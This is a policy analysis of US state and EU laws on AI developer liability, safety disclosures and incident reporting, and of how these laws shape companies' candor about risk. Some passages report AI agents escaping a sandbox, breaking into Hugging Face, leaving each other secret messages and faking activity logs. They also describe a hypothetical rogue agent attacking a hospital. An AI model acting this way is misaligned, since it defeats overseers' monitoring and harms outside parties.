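State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly on February 4, 2026. Under the bill, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it published two safety documents and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million of computing. That probably includes models from OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to PPC Land (2026).

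A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that the model caused or materially enabled. The harm must result either from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting "with no meaningful human intervention" and doing something that would be a crime if a human did it.

These thresholds would give some companies a reason to argue in court that their AI did more harm. Suppose a rogue AI agent seriously injures 99 people and a court values each injury at $10 million. The company could owe $990 million. If the agent injured one more person, the company could owe nothing. Its lawyers would therefore want to prove that there was another victim, and that no human had directed the agent. The company might have to argue that its model was out of control after assuring customers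 that this would not happen.

The immunity does not cover the original hospital attack, because a person used the model to carry it out and the attack involved none of the listed weapons. Suppose instead that an agent breaks into the hospital network on its own, much as OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, and more than 100 patients die.

Even then, families in other states could sue under their own states' laws, and investors could sue under federal securities law. Because the bill deals with liability for harm that has already happened, it would probably not stop a suit like Florida's, which seeks an injunction against future development.

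To qualify, the developer must publish a safety and security protocol with a "high-level summary" of seven subjects, including its tests, risk thresholds, cybersecurity and plans for monitoring a model after release. When it releases the model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes the test results and what it did about them. It may redact both documents to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. The bill requires the developer to have followed its protocol before the release, but doesn't mention the period afterward. A developer that dropped its monitoring plan a month after launch might keep its immunity, unless dropping the plan was reckless.

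A developer with a similar protocol can also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements in the European Union's code of practice for AI, or by letting a US federal agency test its models. The developer does not have to publish anything if it "does not reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or risks between a new model and one it has already evaluated.

### Narrower bargains

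Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would protect a developer from civil suits over errors its product makes while a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the system and its test results, and a specification of how the model should behave. It would have to update these documents within 30 days of discovering a serious new way the product can fail. A developer would lose the protection for recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud. If a doctor relied on a wrong AI diagnosis, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer. The bill would not cover the attack on the hospital network.

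In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that the government license several competing private bodies to decide which AI developers deserve protection from lawsuits. A developer could ask one of these bodies to certify that it meets a "heightened standard of care". Certification would protect the developer from tort suits, which are lawsuits over injury and damage, when customers misuse its models. Civil rights and consumer protection claims could still go ahead. In a shorter outline of the plan, Ball added annual audits and said that a developer would lose protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The government could also revoke the license of a body that was too lax.

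SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney proposed in California in 2025, followed much the same plan. The state's attorney general would approve the certifying bodies. In an early version, certification gave a developer a defense against claims for personal injury and property damage. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, backed the bill, but the legislature did not pass it that year.

| Proposal | What the developer does | Suits it escapes | What ends the protection |
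|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | Publishes a protocol and a report, or uses the EU or federal route | Suits over disasters above the bill's thresholds | Intent or recklessness |
| RISE Act | Publishes a model card and specification and keeps them current | Suits over errors in professional use | Recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud |
| Ball's plan | Passes a licensed private body's inspections | Tort suits over customers' misuse | Recklessness, deceit or gross negligence |

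Ball's plan would cover the original hospital attack, because the attacker misused the model, but not the version with a rogue agent. SB 3444 covers only the rogue-agent version.

### Does immunity make candor cheaper?

All three proposals in the table make an exception to immunity for recklessness. To prove recklessness, the families' lawyers would concentrate on what the company knew, and a candid statement about risk is evidence of that. The proposals would therefore leave companies with a reason to stay silent that complete immunity would remove.

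Suppose the shield cuts the chance of losing in the base example from 30% to 2% for the silent company and from 40% to 12% for the candid one. The silent company's expected loss is then 0.01 × $10 billion × 0.02, or $2 million, and the candid company's is 0.01 × $10 billion × 0.12, or $12 million. Both expect to lose far less than before, but speaking still costs $10 million. The table compares this with the sample clause that would keep a registered risk statement from the jury.

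| Rule | Silent company's expected loss | Candid company's expected loss | Cost of candor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | $30 million | $40 million | $10 million |
| Use restriction | $30 million | $32 million | $2 million |
| Immunity unless reckless | $2 million | $12 million | $10 million |

The 2% and 12% are invented, and the result depends on them. They would be right if, for example, the families had a 40% chance of proving everything except recklessness, and the company's statement raised their chance of proving recklessness from 5% to 30%. That is a large effect for one statement. A vague interview about extinction might raise it only from 5% to 8%, which would cost the company $1.2 million. A memo naming the weakness in hospital networks might raise it to 60%, which would cost $22 million. In the earlier examples, without immunity, similar statements cost roughly $1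 million and $30 million. So immunity might somewhat reduce the cost of the memo, but the memo would still cost the company far more than anything else the safety team could write.

The shield wouldn't reduce punitive damages much either, since a company reckless enough to owe them would usually have lost its immunity. A general counsel might even become more nervous about documents than before, because once the shield has removed almost all of the company's liability, a single memo can bring much of it back.

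Recklessness requires disregarding a risk as well as knowing about it. If a company finds a weakness, publishes a warning and fixes the model before release, the record helps its defense, and publishing may carry less legal risk than staying silent. The immunity therefore works best for companies that act on their warnings. It works badly for a chief executive who announces a 10% chance of catastrophe and releases the model anyway, because a plaintiff's lawyer would call that a textbook case of recklessness. Many public warnings by AI executives look more like the second case.

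SB 3444's exemption for similar models gives developers another reason to keep quiet. A developer can skip publication for a new model if it reasonably foresees no material difference from the last model it evaluated. An engineer who emails a colleague that "this one is much better at breaking into networks" creates evidence that the company foresaw a difference. If the company had relied on the exemption, it could lose its immunity because of that email, without any proof of recklessness.

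### Detail or formality

In the example, the shield is worth $28 million to a company that would otherwise say nothing, because it cuts expected losses from $30 million to $2 million. A two-page transparency report that barely meets the requirements earns the same protection as a frank two-hundred-page one. Further detail about a danger earns the company no more immunity and may help a plaintiff prove the company knew about it. Lawyers would therefore have a strong reason to aim for the shortest report that qualifies.

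The protocol has a similar problem. A developer loses the shield if it fails to follow its protocol before release, so each specific promise is another way to lose $28 million. Promising to "test every model for at least six weeks" is risky if a competitor might force an early launch, whereas a promise to "conduct appropriate testing" is almost impossible to break. Companies already have a reason to prefer vague wording, because Florida's lawyers are quoting OpenAI's own safety framework against it.

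Companies could redact what detail remained, because SB 3444 gives no official the job of reviewing redactions. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, criticizes nearly identical wording in a proposal for federal law that OpenAI published in June, calling the permitted grounds for redaction "broad enough to absorb almost anything". An annual audit would not solve this if the auditor only checked whether the company had followed its own framework. Khan recommends a fixed list of what each report must contain, someone to settle disputes over redactions, and a confidential, unredacted copy for a regulator. The RISE Act is stricter about redactions than SB 3444, since it would let a company withhold trade secrets only if they had no bearing on safety, and would require a written reason.

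Illinois might also have granted immunity in exchange for promises that companies had already made. In its June proposal, which Khan reproduces, OpenAI notes that frontier developers were already working with the federal government on testing before release, and that US companies had signed the EU code. Those steps are close to the bill's two alternative routes to immunity, so some developers might have needed little more than new paperwork to qualify.

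A law could instead reward detail by giving immunity only for dangers the developer had specifically described before the harm occurred, and by barring plaintiffs from using the description to prove recklessness. If a company that had published the weakness in hospital networks then had a 2% chance of losing, while one that had kept it secret still had a 30% chance, the cost of candor would be 0.01 × $10 billion × (0.02 − 0.30), or minus $28 million, so publishing would save the company $28 million on average.

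But such a law would let a company announce a danger, do nothing about it and leave the victims unpaid. The company might also publish hundreds of hazards to cover itself. The legislature could require it to fix the problem as well, but then somebody would have to judge whether the fix was adequate. Ball's private inspectors could do that, though developers might favor the most lenient ones. And if plaintiffs could obtain what a developer told its inspector, the developer would have much the same reason to be guarded with the inspector as with the public.

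### The case for the bargain, and against it

OpenAI argued for SB 3444 mainly on grounds of consistent regulation, safety and access, rather than free speech. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team testified that inconsistent state laws "could create friction without meaningfully improving safety", and that state laws work better when they lead toward a federal standard. A spokesperson said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while keeping the technology available to people and businesses.

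Ball argues, more ambitiously, that government agencies will adapt too slowly to AI and that lawsuits have their own shortcomings during the transition to advanced systems. The plan could also help companies share safety information. Antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to do this directly, and Ball suggests that a private governance body could pass the information between them.

A voluntary trade may also survive a court challenge that would defeat a mandate. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content, because the law probably violated their right not to speak. A company that publishes in exchange for immunity would find it harder to argue that its right had been violated.

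Anthropic opposed SB 3444 even though it would have received the same immunity. Cesar Fernandez, who handles its relations with state governments, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). That is an overstatement, because the bill shields developers only from liability for very large disasters, and not if they acted recklessly. Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would set up an incident reporting system, make developers liable for certain harms to children, and require them to publish safety plans. Anthropic's position went against its narrow financial interest, but it also suited a company that presents itself as more careful than its competitors.

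The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, objected that there was no good reason to reduce existing companies' liability. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, cited a poll in which 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies. As Wisor described it, the poll question left out the publication duties and the exception for recklessness, so the poll is a better guide to the politics of the bill than to public opinion of the trade it offers.

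Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked on state bills to increase developers' liability, told Munis that the bill offered near-total protection in return for "a very weak requirement". His main concern is that companies need the threat of liability to take extreme risks seriously. In the example, fear of the families' lawsuit gives the silent company reason to spend up to $30 million to eliminate the danger. With the shield, that falls to $2 million, while the expected harm to the victims stays at $100 million. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, submitted to a California working group on frontier AI, Weil, Arnold and Bullock call limits on tort liability "a risky bet" while nobody knows how large the risks are or how to reduce them reliably.

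SB 3444 added little regulation of its own, and a developer that published nothing would only lose the shield. This weakens an answer supporters could give, that reputation and regulation would still push companies to be careful.

The nuclear industry's liability bargain treats victims better than SB 3444, which had no fund for them. Under the Price-Anderson Act, nuclear operators contribute to shared insurance that pays once a plant's own coverage runs out. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the insurance pools paid about $71 million for claims and legal costs, PPC Land reports. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI suggested requiring AI companies to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to work out how large the risks are. Weil warned against copying the nuclear arrangement without its regulation, because scientists understand how to prevent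 a meltdown much better than how to prevent an AI disaster.

### OpenAI changes its position

*OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) covered OpenAI's support for the bill in April. Within days, the bill's sponsor, Cunningham, began backing away from the immunity. He wrote to Politico that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include "sweeping liability relief" and that Illinois would keep holding corporations responsible for negligence.

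According to *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), Niedermeyer submitted new testimony in mid-May stating plainly that OpenAI did not back the bill's "liability safe harbor". Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reported the reversal and suggested that the company had recognized where political opinion was heading. That seems likely, since the bill's text had not become more generous to developers in the meantime.

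The Illinois Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, the last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracking service, also lists it as in committee. The full Senate never voted on the bill, and it will expire when the legislature's term ends in January 2027 unless lawmakers revive it first.

In its June proposal for a federal law, OpenAI cited another Illinois bill, SB 315 on audits, as a model. It also accepted liability for severe harms with "no blanket safe harbor". The word "blanket" leaves room for a narrower safe harbor. Khan notes that the proposal states the principle of liability without turning it into a legal standard.

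### The Treasury's refusal

On September 15, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the "best way to guarantee safety" was to hold AI companies "liable for what they build and generate", according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). Fortune confirmed the administration's position a week later. In *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* (Pringle, 2026), Bessent imagined an AI company asking the government to "take the liability off of our hands" while one of its employees warns of a 10% chance of extinction, and said the administration would refuse.

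The example resembles a warning that month from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at no more than 10%. It is less clear which request for immunity Bessent had in mind, given OpenAI's statement in June. Bessent's reasoning seems sound as far as it goes, because the more likely a disaster is, the more it matters that companies have a reason to prevent it. But it also makes a researcher's honest forecast an argument against legal relief for the researcher's employer, so a company hoping for immunity might conclude that its staff should stop giving such estimates.

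The refusal doesn't establish how much liability AI companies now face. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that legal experts doubt existing law is strong enough for the federal government to hold companies accountable for what their agents do. Courts also have few precedents for dividing responsibility between a developer and its customers. If courts turn out to be lenient, victims would lose less from immunity than its critics fear, but companies would also value it less and publish less to get it.

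Congress could also demand disclosure without offering immunity. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July, would require model cards, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If Illinois had enacted SB 3444, such a federal law would probably have ended its immunity, because SB 3444 stops applying once overlapping federal requirements exist.

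The administration has since moved toward more limited protection. In October its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies to report incidents immediately or face unspecified consequences. In mid-November it urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical security incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Officials reportedly said that the existing standards for taking action could discourage information sharing. The recommendation is compatible with Bessent's refusal because it applies to penalties from federal regulators and not to private lawsuits.

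## California's SB 53 and its penalty for misleading statements

California requires the largest AI developers to publish safety information and can fine them for misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It gives AI developers no immunity for publishing safety information. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. A year before signing it, he had vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener.

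In the hospital example, the company compared speaking with saying nothing. SB 53 requires the company to say something, so its lawyers have to decide how frank to be.

### What developers must disclose

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

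| Document | Who must produce it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers | The public | Always online; reviewed yearly, with major changes published and explained within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, but only large ones must summarize risk assessments | The public | By the time a new model is released |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
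| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |

The framework describes how the company approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model working inside the company will get around oversight. The company must also comply with the framework. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

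The act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

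The original hospital attack probably falls outside this definition, even if 60 patients died, because a person directed it. If an agent had escaped control and attacked the hospital on its own, the company would have to report it even if only one patient were injured, because the act separately covers any loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

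Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalties apply to a large developer that fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes a prohibited false statement, or doesn't follow its own framework. Smaller frontier developers are also bound by the ban on false statements, but the penalties don't cover them.

In the invented figures for the hospital case, a memo naming the exact weakness added $30 million to the company's expected liability. A company that cared only about money would rather pay a $1 million fine than publish such a memo. It will seldom face that choice, because the act requires summaries, which can leave the weakness out.

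### No protection in private lawsuits

SB 53 does not stop plaintiffs from using these documents in private lawsuits. The families' lawyers can download the framework and the transparency report and offer them as the company's own statements.

The confidential documents have only a little more protection. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets anyone request documents from a state agency, so a journalist can't use that law to get them. But the exemption covers the state's copy, and the families can ask for the company's copy in discovery. A judge may order their lawyers not to publish it, but they could still show it to the jury. Under the act's closing provisions, its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law".

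SB 53 lacks the stronger protections that legislatures have written for some other compulsory reports. California's vehicle code bars the use of required accident reports as evidence in a trial over the accident. Federal law makes hospitals report deaths linked to medical devices and keeps those reports out of private lawsuits unless the hospital knew the information was false.

SB 53's definitions may help plaintiffs. Under the act, a catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable", so plaintiffs' lawyers will argue that a company that reported one to the state conceded foreseeability, which they need for a negligence claim. The company can answer that it was assessing whether a risk existed, not conceding that one did. The act could have prevented this argument by stating that a report is not an admission.

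A violation could also matter in private suits. California courts can presume negligence when a defendant breaks a safety law and the violation causes the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent. Posting a required disclosure late would rarely injure anyone, but skipping a safeguard promised in the framework might. California's Supreme Court has also let private plaintiffs base unfair-competition claims on some laws that give them no right to sue directly. It is unclear whether courts would allow this for SB 53, since only the attorney general can collect its penalties.

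A company may fear the state more than any other reader. The Office of Emergency Services cannot fine anyone, but it may pass incident reports to other state agencies and the federal government, and the act does not forbid the attorney general from using them. The FAA had NASA collect pilots' reports to avoid the same problem.

### The ban on false and misleading statements

A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. The ban covers interviews, blog posts and testimony because it is not limited to official documents. Like the securities rule on half-truths, it penalizes misleading speech but not pure silence.

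The ban does not apply to a statement that was "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". The legislature added this exception late. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists it among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The exception applies only if a statement was both made in good faith and reasonable. An executive who sincerely believes something foolish acts in good faith but may not be reasonable. The act doesn't assign the burden of proving these conditions, and courts often place it on the party relying on an exception. If they do so here, once the state had shown a statement to be misleading, the company would have to justify it, perhaps by producing emails that show the basis for it.

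### Does the ban reward silence?

Soon after Newsom signed the act, tlevin posted an explainer, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk. One commenter objected that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, since somebody might judge any statement false or misleading. tlevin pointed to the exception and guessed that the state would struggle to prove bad faith. The commenter replied that saying nothing in interviews and posts was probably even safer, and added that the pressure to stay silent would be worst for opinions far from the prevailing view, as with COVID-19.

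tlevin conceded that this would be a problem if the ban were the bill's only provision. But the act also makes companies publish a framework and summaries of their risk assessments, so they can't avoid the subject. The commenter answered that those duties do nothing to change the incentive in podcasts and blog posts. By the end they disagreed less than it first appeared. The commenter had not meant to judge the whole bill, and tlevin put the defense conditionally: if companies have to say detailed enough things about catastrophic risk, then a penalty for bad-faith falsehoods does more good than harm.

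The commenter's argument is weakest for an alarming forecast. To fine the company over "There is a 10% chance this ends in catastrophe", the attorney general would have to show that the chief executive was talking about the company's own models and not AI in general. A year without a catastrophe wouldn't prove the forecast false, so the state would need something like a private email in which the executive put the chance at 1%. An elected attorney general also has little to gain from punishing a company for warning the public too strongly. If the chance of a maximum fine is one in a thousand, the forecast costs the company $1,000 in fines on average, compared with the $10 million it adds in the families' lawsuit.

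The forecast becomes more dangerous for the company if its compulsory transparency report for the same model calls catastrophic risk "low", because the attorney general could use the interview to argue that the report misled the public. The company's general counsel can fix the contradiction by making the report franker, but asking the chief executive to stop giving numbers is quicker. Gray and Noveroske, in a law firm's guidance on the act, recommend that the general counsel review frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. This ordinary advice means that the person who checks the documents will also notice when an interview conflicts with them. So the commenter may be right that SB 53 discourages frank interviews, though mainly because of the disclosure duties that tlevin cited in defense of the act.

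A reassuring statement is much easier to test. "Our models cannot leave the test environment" describes the present, and it is false if a model has already left. If the chief executive knew that, the statement was not made in good faith. If the company had ignored signs of an escape, the statement was probably not reasonable either. If the state had a 20% chance of winning the maximum fine, the statement would cost the company $200,000 on average. That won't stop a profitable product launch, but a finding that the company misled the public would help other plaintiffs. If the company decides to say nothing, the public loses only a false assurance.

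The COVID-19 comparison may now apply better to optimists. In 2025 an executive who forecast disaster could look eccentric, but by late 2026 the heads of several leading developers had given such warnings. An executive who sincerely puts the risk at zero is now further from the industry's prevailing view and might have more trouble showing that the statement was reasonable. The ban could therefore discourage some honest reassurance as well as dishonest reassurance.

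The ban has not visibly stopped people at AI companies from raising alarm in public. It had been in force for eight months when Amodei and OpenAI's Kai Chen gave their blunt warnings in September. Nobody can count the interviews that executives declined, but the expected fines for alarming speech are so small that a large effect would be surprising.

tlevin's defense depends on how much the compulsory documents reveal. The committee's analysis says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for them. In a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, list the required level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. A company can satisfy the present text with a summary saying that it tested for cyberattack capabilities and judged its safeguards adequate. That would prevent complete silence,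 but a hospital could do nothing with it.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the price of a precise promise

In the first public accusation under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a model without the safeguards its own safety framework calls for. The model was GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in early February 2026. Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the framework calls for special safeguards at that level, meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

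OpenAI said it had complied with the law. It read its framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and it said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model.

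Critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public tests of how well models work independently. OpenAI itself said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

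The statute puts OpenAI in a more awkward position than the press coverage suggests, because its good-faith exception covers only statements. The exception would help OpenAI if the state accused it of misleading the public about its compliance. But failing to follow the framework is a separate violation with no good-faith defense. If a court read the framework as the Midas Project does, OpenAI's honest belief in a different reading might reduce the penalty but would not excuse the violation.

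As with the protocol in SB 3444, vaguer wording would have been safer for the company. OpenAI had named a threshold and attached specific measures to it, then announced that its model had crossed the threshold. A cautious lawyer might conclude that the next framework should say the company "may consider" such measures. SB 53 allows that, as long as the company publishes any major change and its reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it.

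The precise promises that expose a company to penalties also make its framework useful. Outsiders noticed the possible breach within days because the promise was specific enough to check. But SB 53 punishes a company for breaking a promise without rewarding it for making a precise one. A legislature could require each framework to state measurable thresholds and the measures they trigger, which would give cautious companies less room to be vague.

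No public ruling has settled who was right. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### The breach that California did not count

The Hugging Face breach tested the reporting duty five months later. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody was injured, and the damage was far less than $1 billion.

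An incident can also meet the definition without causing injury if a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The act excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats OpenAI's test as such an evaluation. The exclusion looks narrower, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff. METR, one of the outside groups that studied the breach, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could argue that this met the definition. But Snow testified before METR's findings came out, and his office later told Mission Local that the act was not meant to cover every cyber incident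 at an AI company.

An earlier draft would probably have covered the breach, because it counted loss of control of a model even if no one was hurt. The legislature added the injury requirement in the last round of amendments, according to tlevin's explainer. Wiener told Mission Local that he thought SB 1047 would have covered the breach too.

Under this threshold, a company usually has to report an incident only after someone has been hurt, when a lawsuit is likely and its lawyers are most guarded. A near miss would be easier to report frankly because nobody was injured, although plaintiffs could still use the report to prove what the company knew if a similar failure later killed someone. KQED notes that officials cannot know how often models have escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized summaries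 of incidents, but the first may contain little if the office keeps reading the definition this way.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". An empty file could mean that nothing reportable has happened or that companies have not reported what did. The state has no routine way to tell which. Before the act took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that enforcement would depend on the press, tips from insiders and the attorney general's suspicions.

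On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the act, which it had lobbied against the year before. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, the company wanted the law to require stricter security throughout development and to make developers monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the costs could create a "moat" against smaller rivals, though he thought the protections might also be necessary. OpenAI had argued in 2025 that such burdens were harder on small companies.

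A duty to monitor would address companies' incentive not to look for problems. A company that doesn't monitor its models has nothing to disclose and leaves fewer records for plaintiffs. Wagner described the same incentive for makers of toxic chemicals. OpenAI's proposal would make failing to monitor illegal. But the monitoring records would still be open to discovery, and as Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the proposal, it covered monitoring and security, not a lower threshold for reporting incidents to the state. A developer could record its model breaking into another company and still have no duty under SB 53 to report it.

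### New York's deadlines and Illinois's auditors

New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. An amendment signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The laws still differ in areas including the deadline for reporting incidents and the penalties. Under the terms Governor Kathy Hochul announced when she signed the act, developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. Penalties for failing to report or making a false statement are up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones.

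The shorter deadline gives lawyers less time to polish a report, but it forces a company to describe an event it may not yet understand. OpenAI needed days to work out that its own agents were behind the Hugging Face breach. A company worried about a false-statement penalty will probably file a few cautious sentences and add details later. The higher penalty for repeat violations is still small compared with the damages in a large injury suit.

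Unlike California's SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 requires AI companies to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, and Dunne (2026) writes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that no other US jurisdiction has this requirement. California's legislature had removed a similar one, due to start in 2030, from SB 53.

An auditor could have asked OpenAI in private which safeguards it had applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, without waiting for a watchdog to compare two public documents. Audits also make a false statement harder to keep up, because someone outside the company has seen its records. But a company that promises little will easily pass an audit, and without legal protection its staff may be as guarded with an auditor as with the private inspectors in Ball's plan.

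### Enforcement up to December 2026

There is no public sign that California had collected a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026).

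The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition law and a nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The case could still involve SB 53, because an unfair-competition claim can rest on violations of other laws. But the state led its biggest case against an AI developer with older, broader laws. The unfair-competition law already covered deceptive business practices before SB 53, which is another reason to doubt that the new ban changed companies' legal risk much.

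In the complaint, Bonta's lawyers say OpenAI "assured the public" that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. They present that assurance as part of how the company misled people. They also use what OpenAI understood about its models' abilities as evidence that it knew they were dangerous, which they say made the attack "entirely foreseeable". A company reading the complaint has good reason to stop making confident claims about its safeguards. It also has a reason to be careful about recording what its models can do, and SB 53 doesn't protect any of those records from being used this way.

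On December 7, Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act, a bill to expand SB 53. It would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). The extension to development matters most for candor about near misses, because the Hugging Face breach and the wiki incident both involved models being tested.

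### What federal preemption would remove

A federal law could override, or preempt, SB 53, which by its own terms does not apply where federal law preempts it. The federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In December 2025, Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected to a suggestion that the Federal Communications Commission might preempt state AI laws. A year later, Congress had still not agreed on national rules, White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

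If Congress preempted state laws on frontier AI and put nothing in their place, developers would no longer have to publish frameworks or transparency reports, send California their internal-use summaries, or report incidents. They could drop a promised safeguard without breaking state transparency law. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its protections for employees would also end.

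Private lawsuits would probably survive unless Congress also overrode state injury law. The families could still sue the company, quoting its chief executive and using every framework and report it had already published. Securities law would still apply to what public companies tell investors. A developer would face nearly the same legal risk from speaking as before, but would again be free to say nothing. That would be worse for candor than either SB 53 or a complete ban on the lawsuits.

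Preemption could work differently. SB 53 already lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's rule, if the federal rule is at least as strict. Congress could pass such a rule and also bar private plaintiffs from using the reports as evidence in state and federal courts, a protection that California left out.

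## Incident reporting under the EU AI Act

The European Union already requires companies to report incidents confidentially and backs the requirement with large fines. As of July 2025, only the EU and China had adopted such mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

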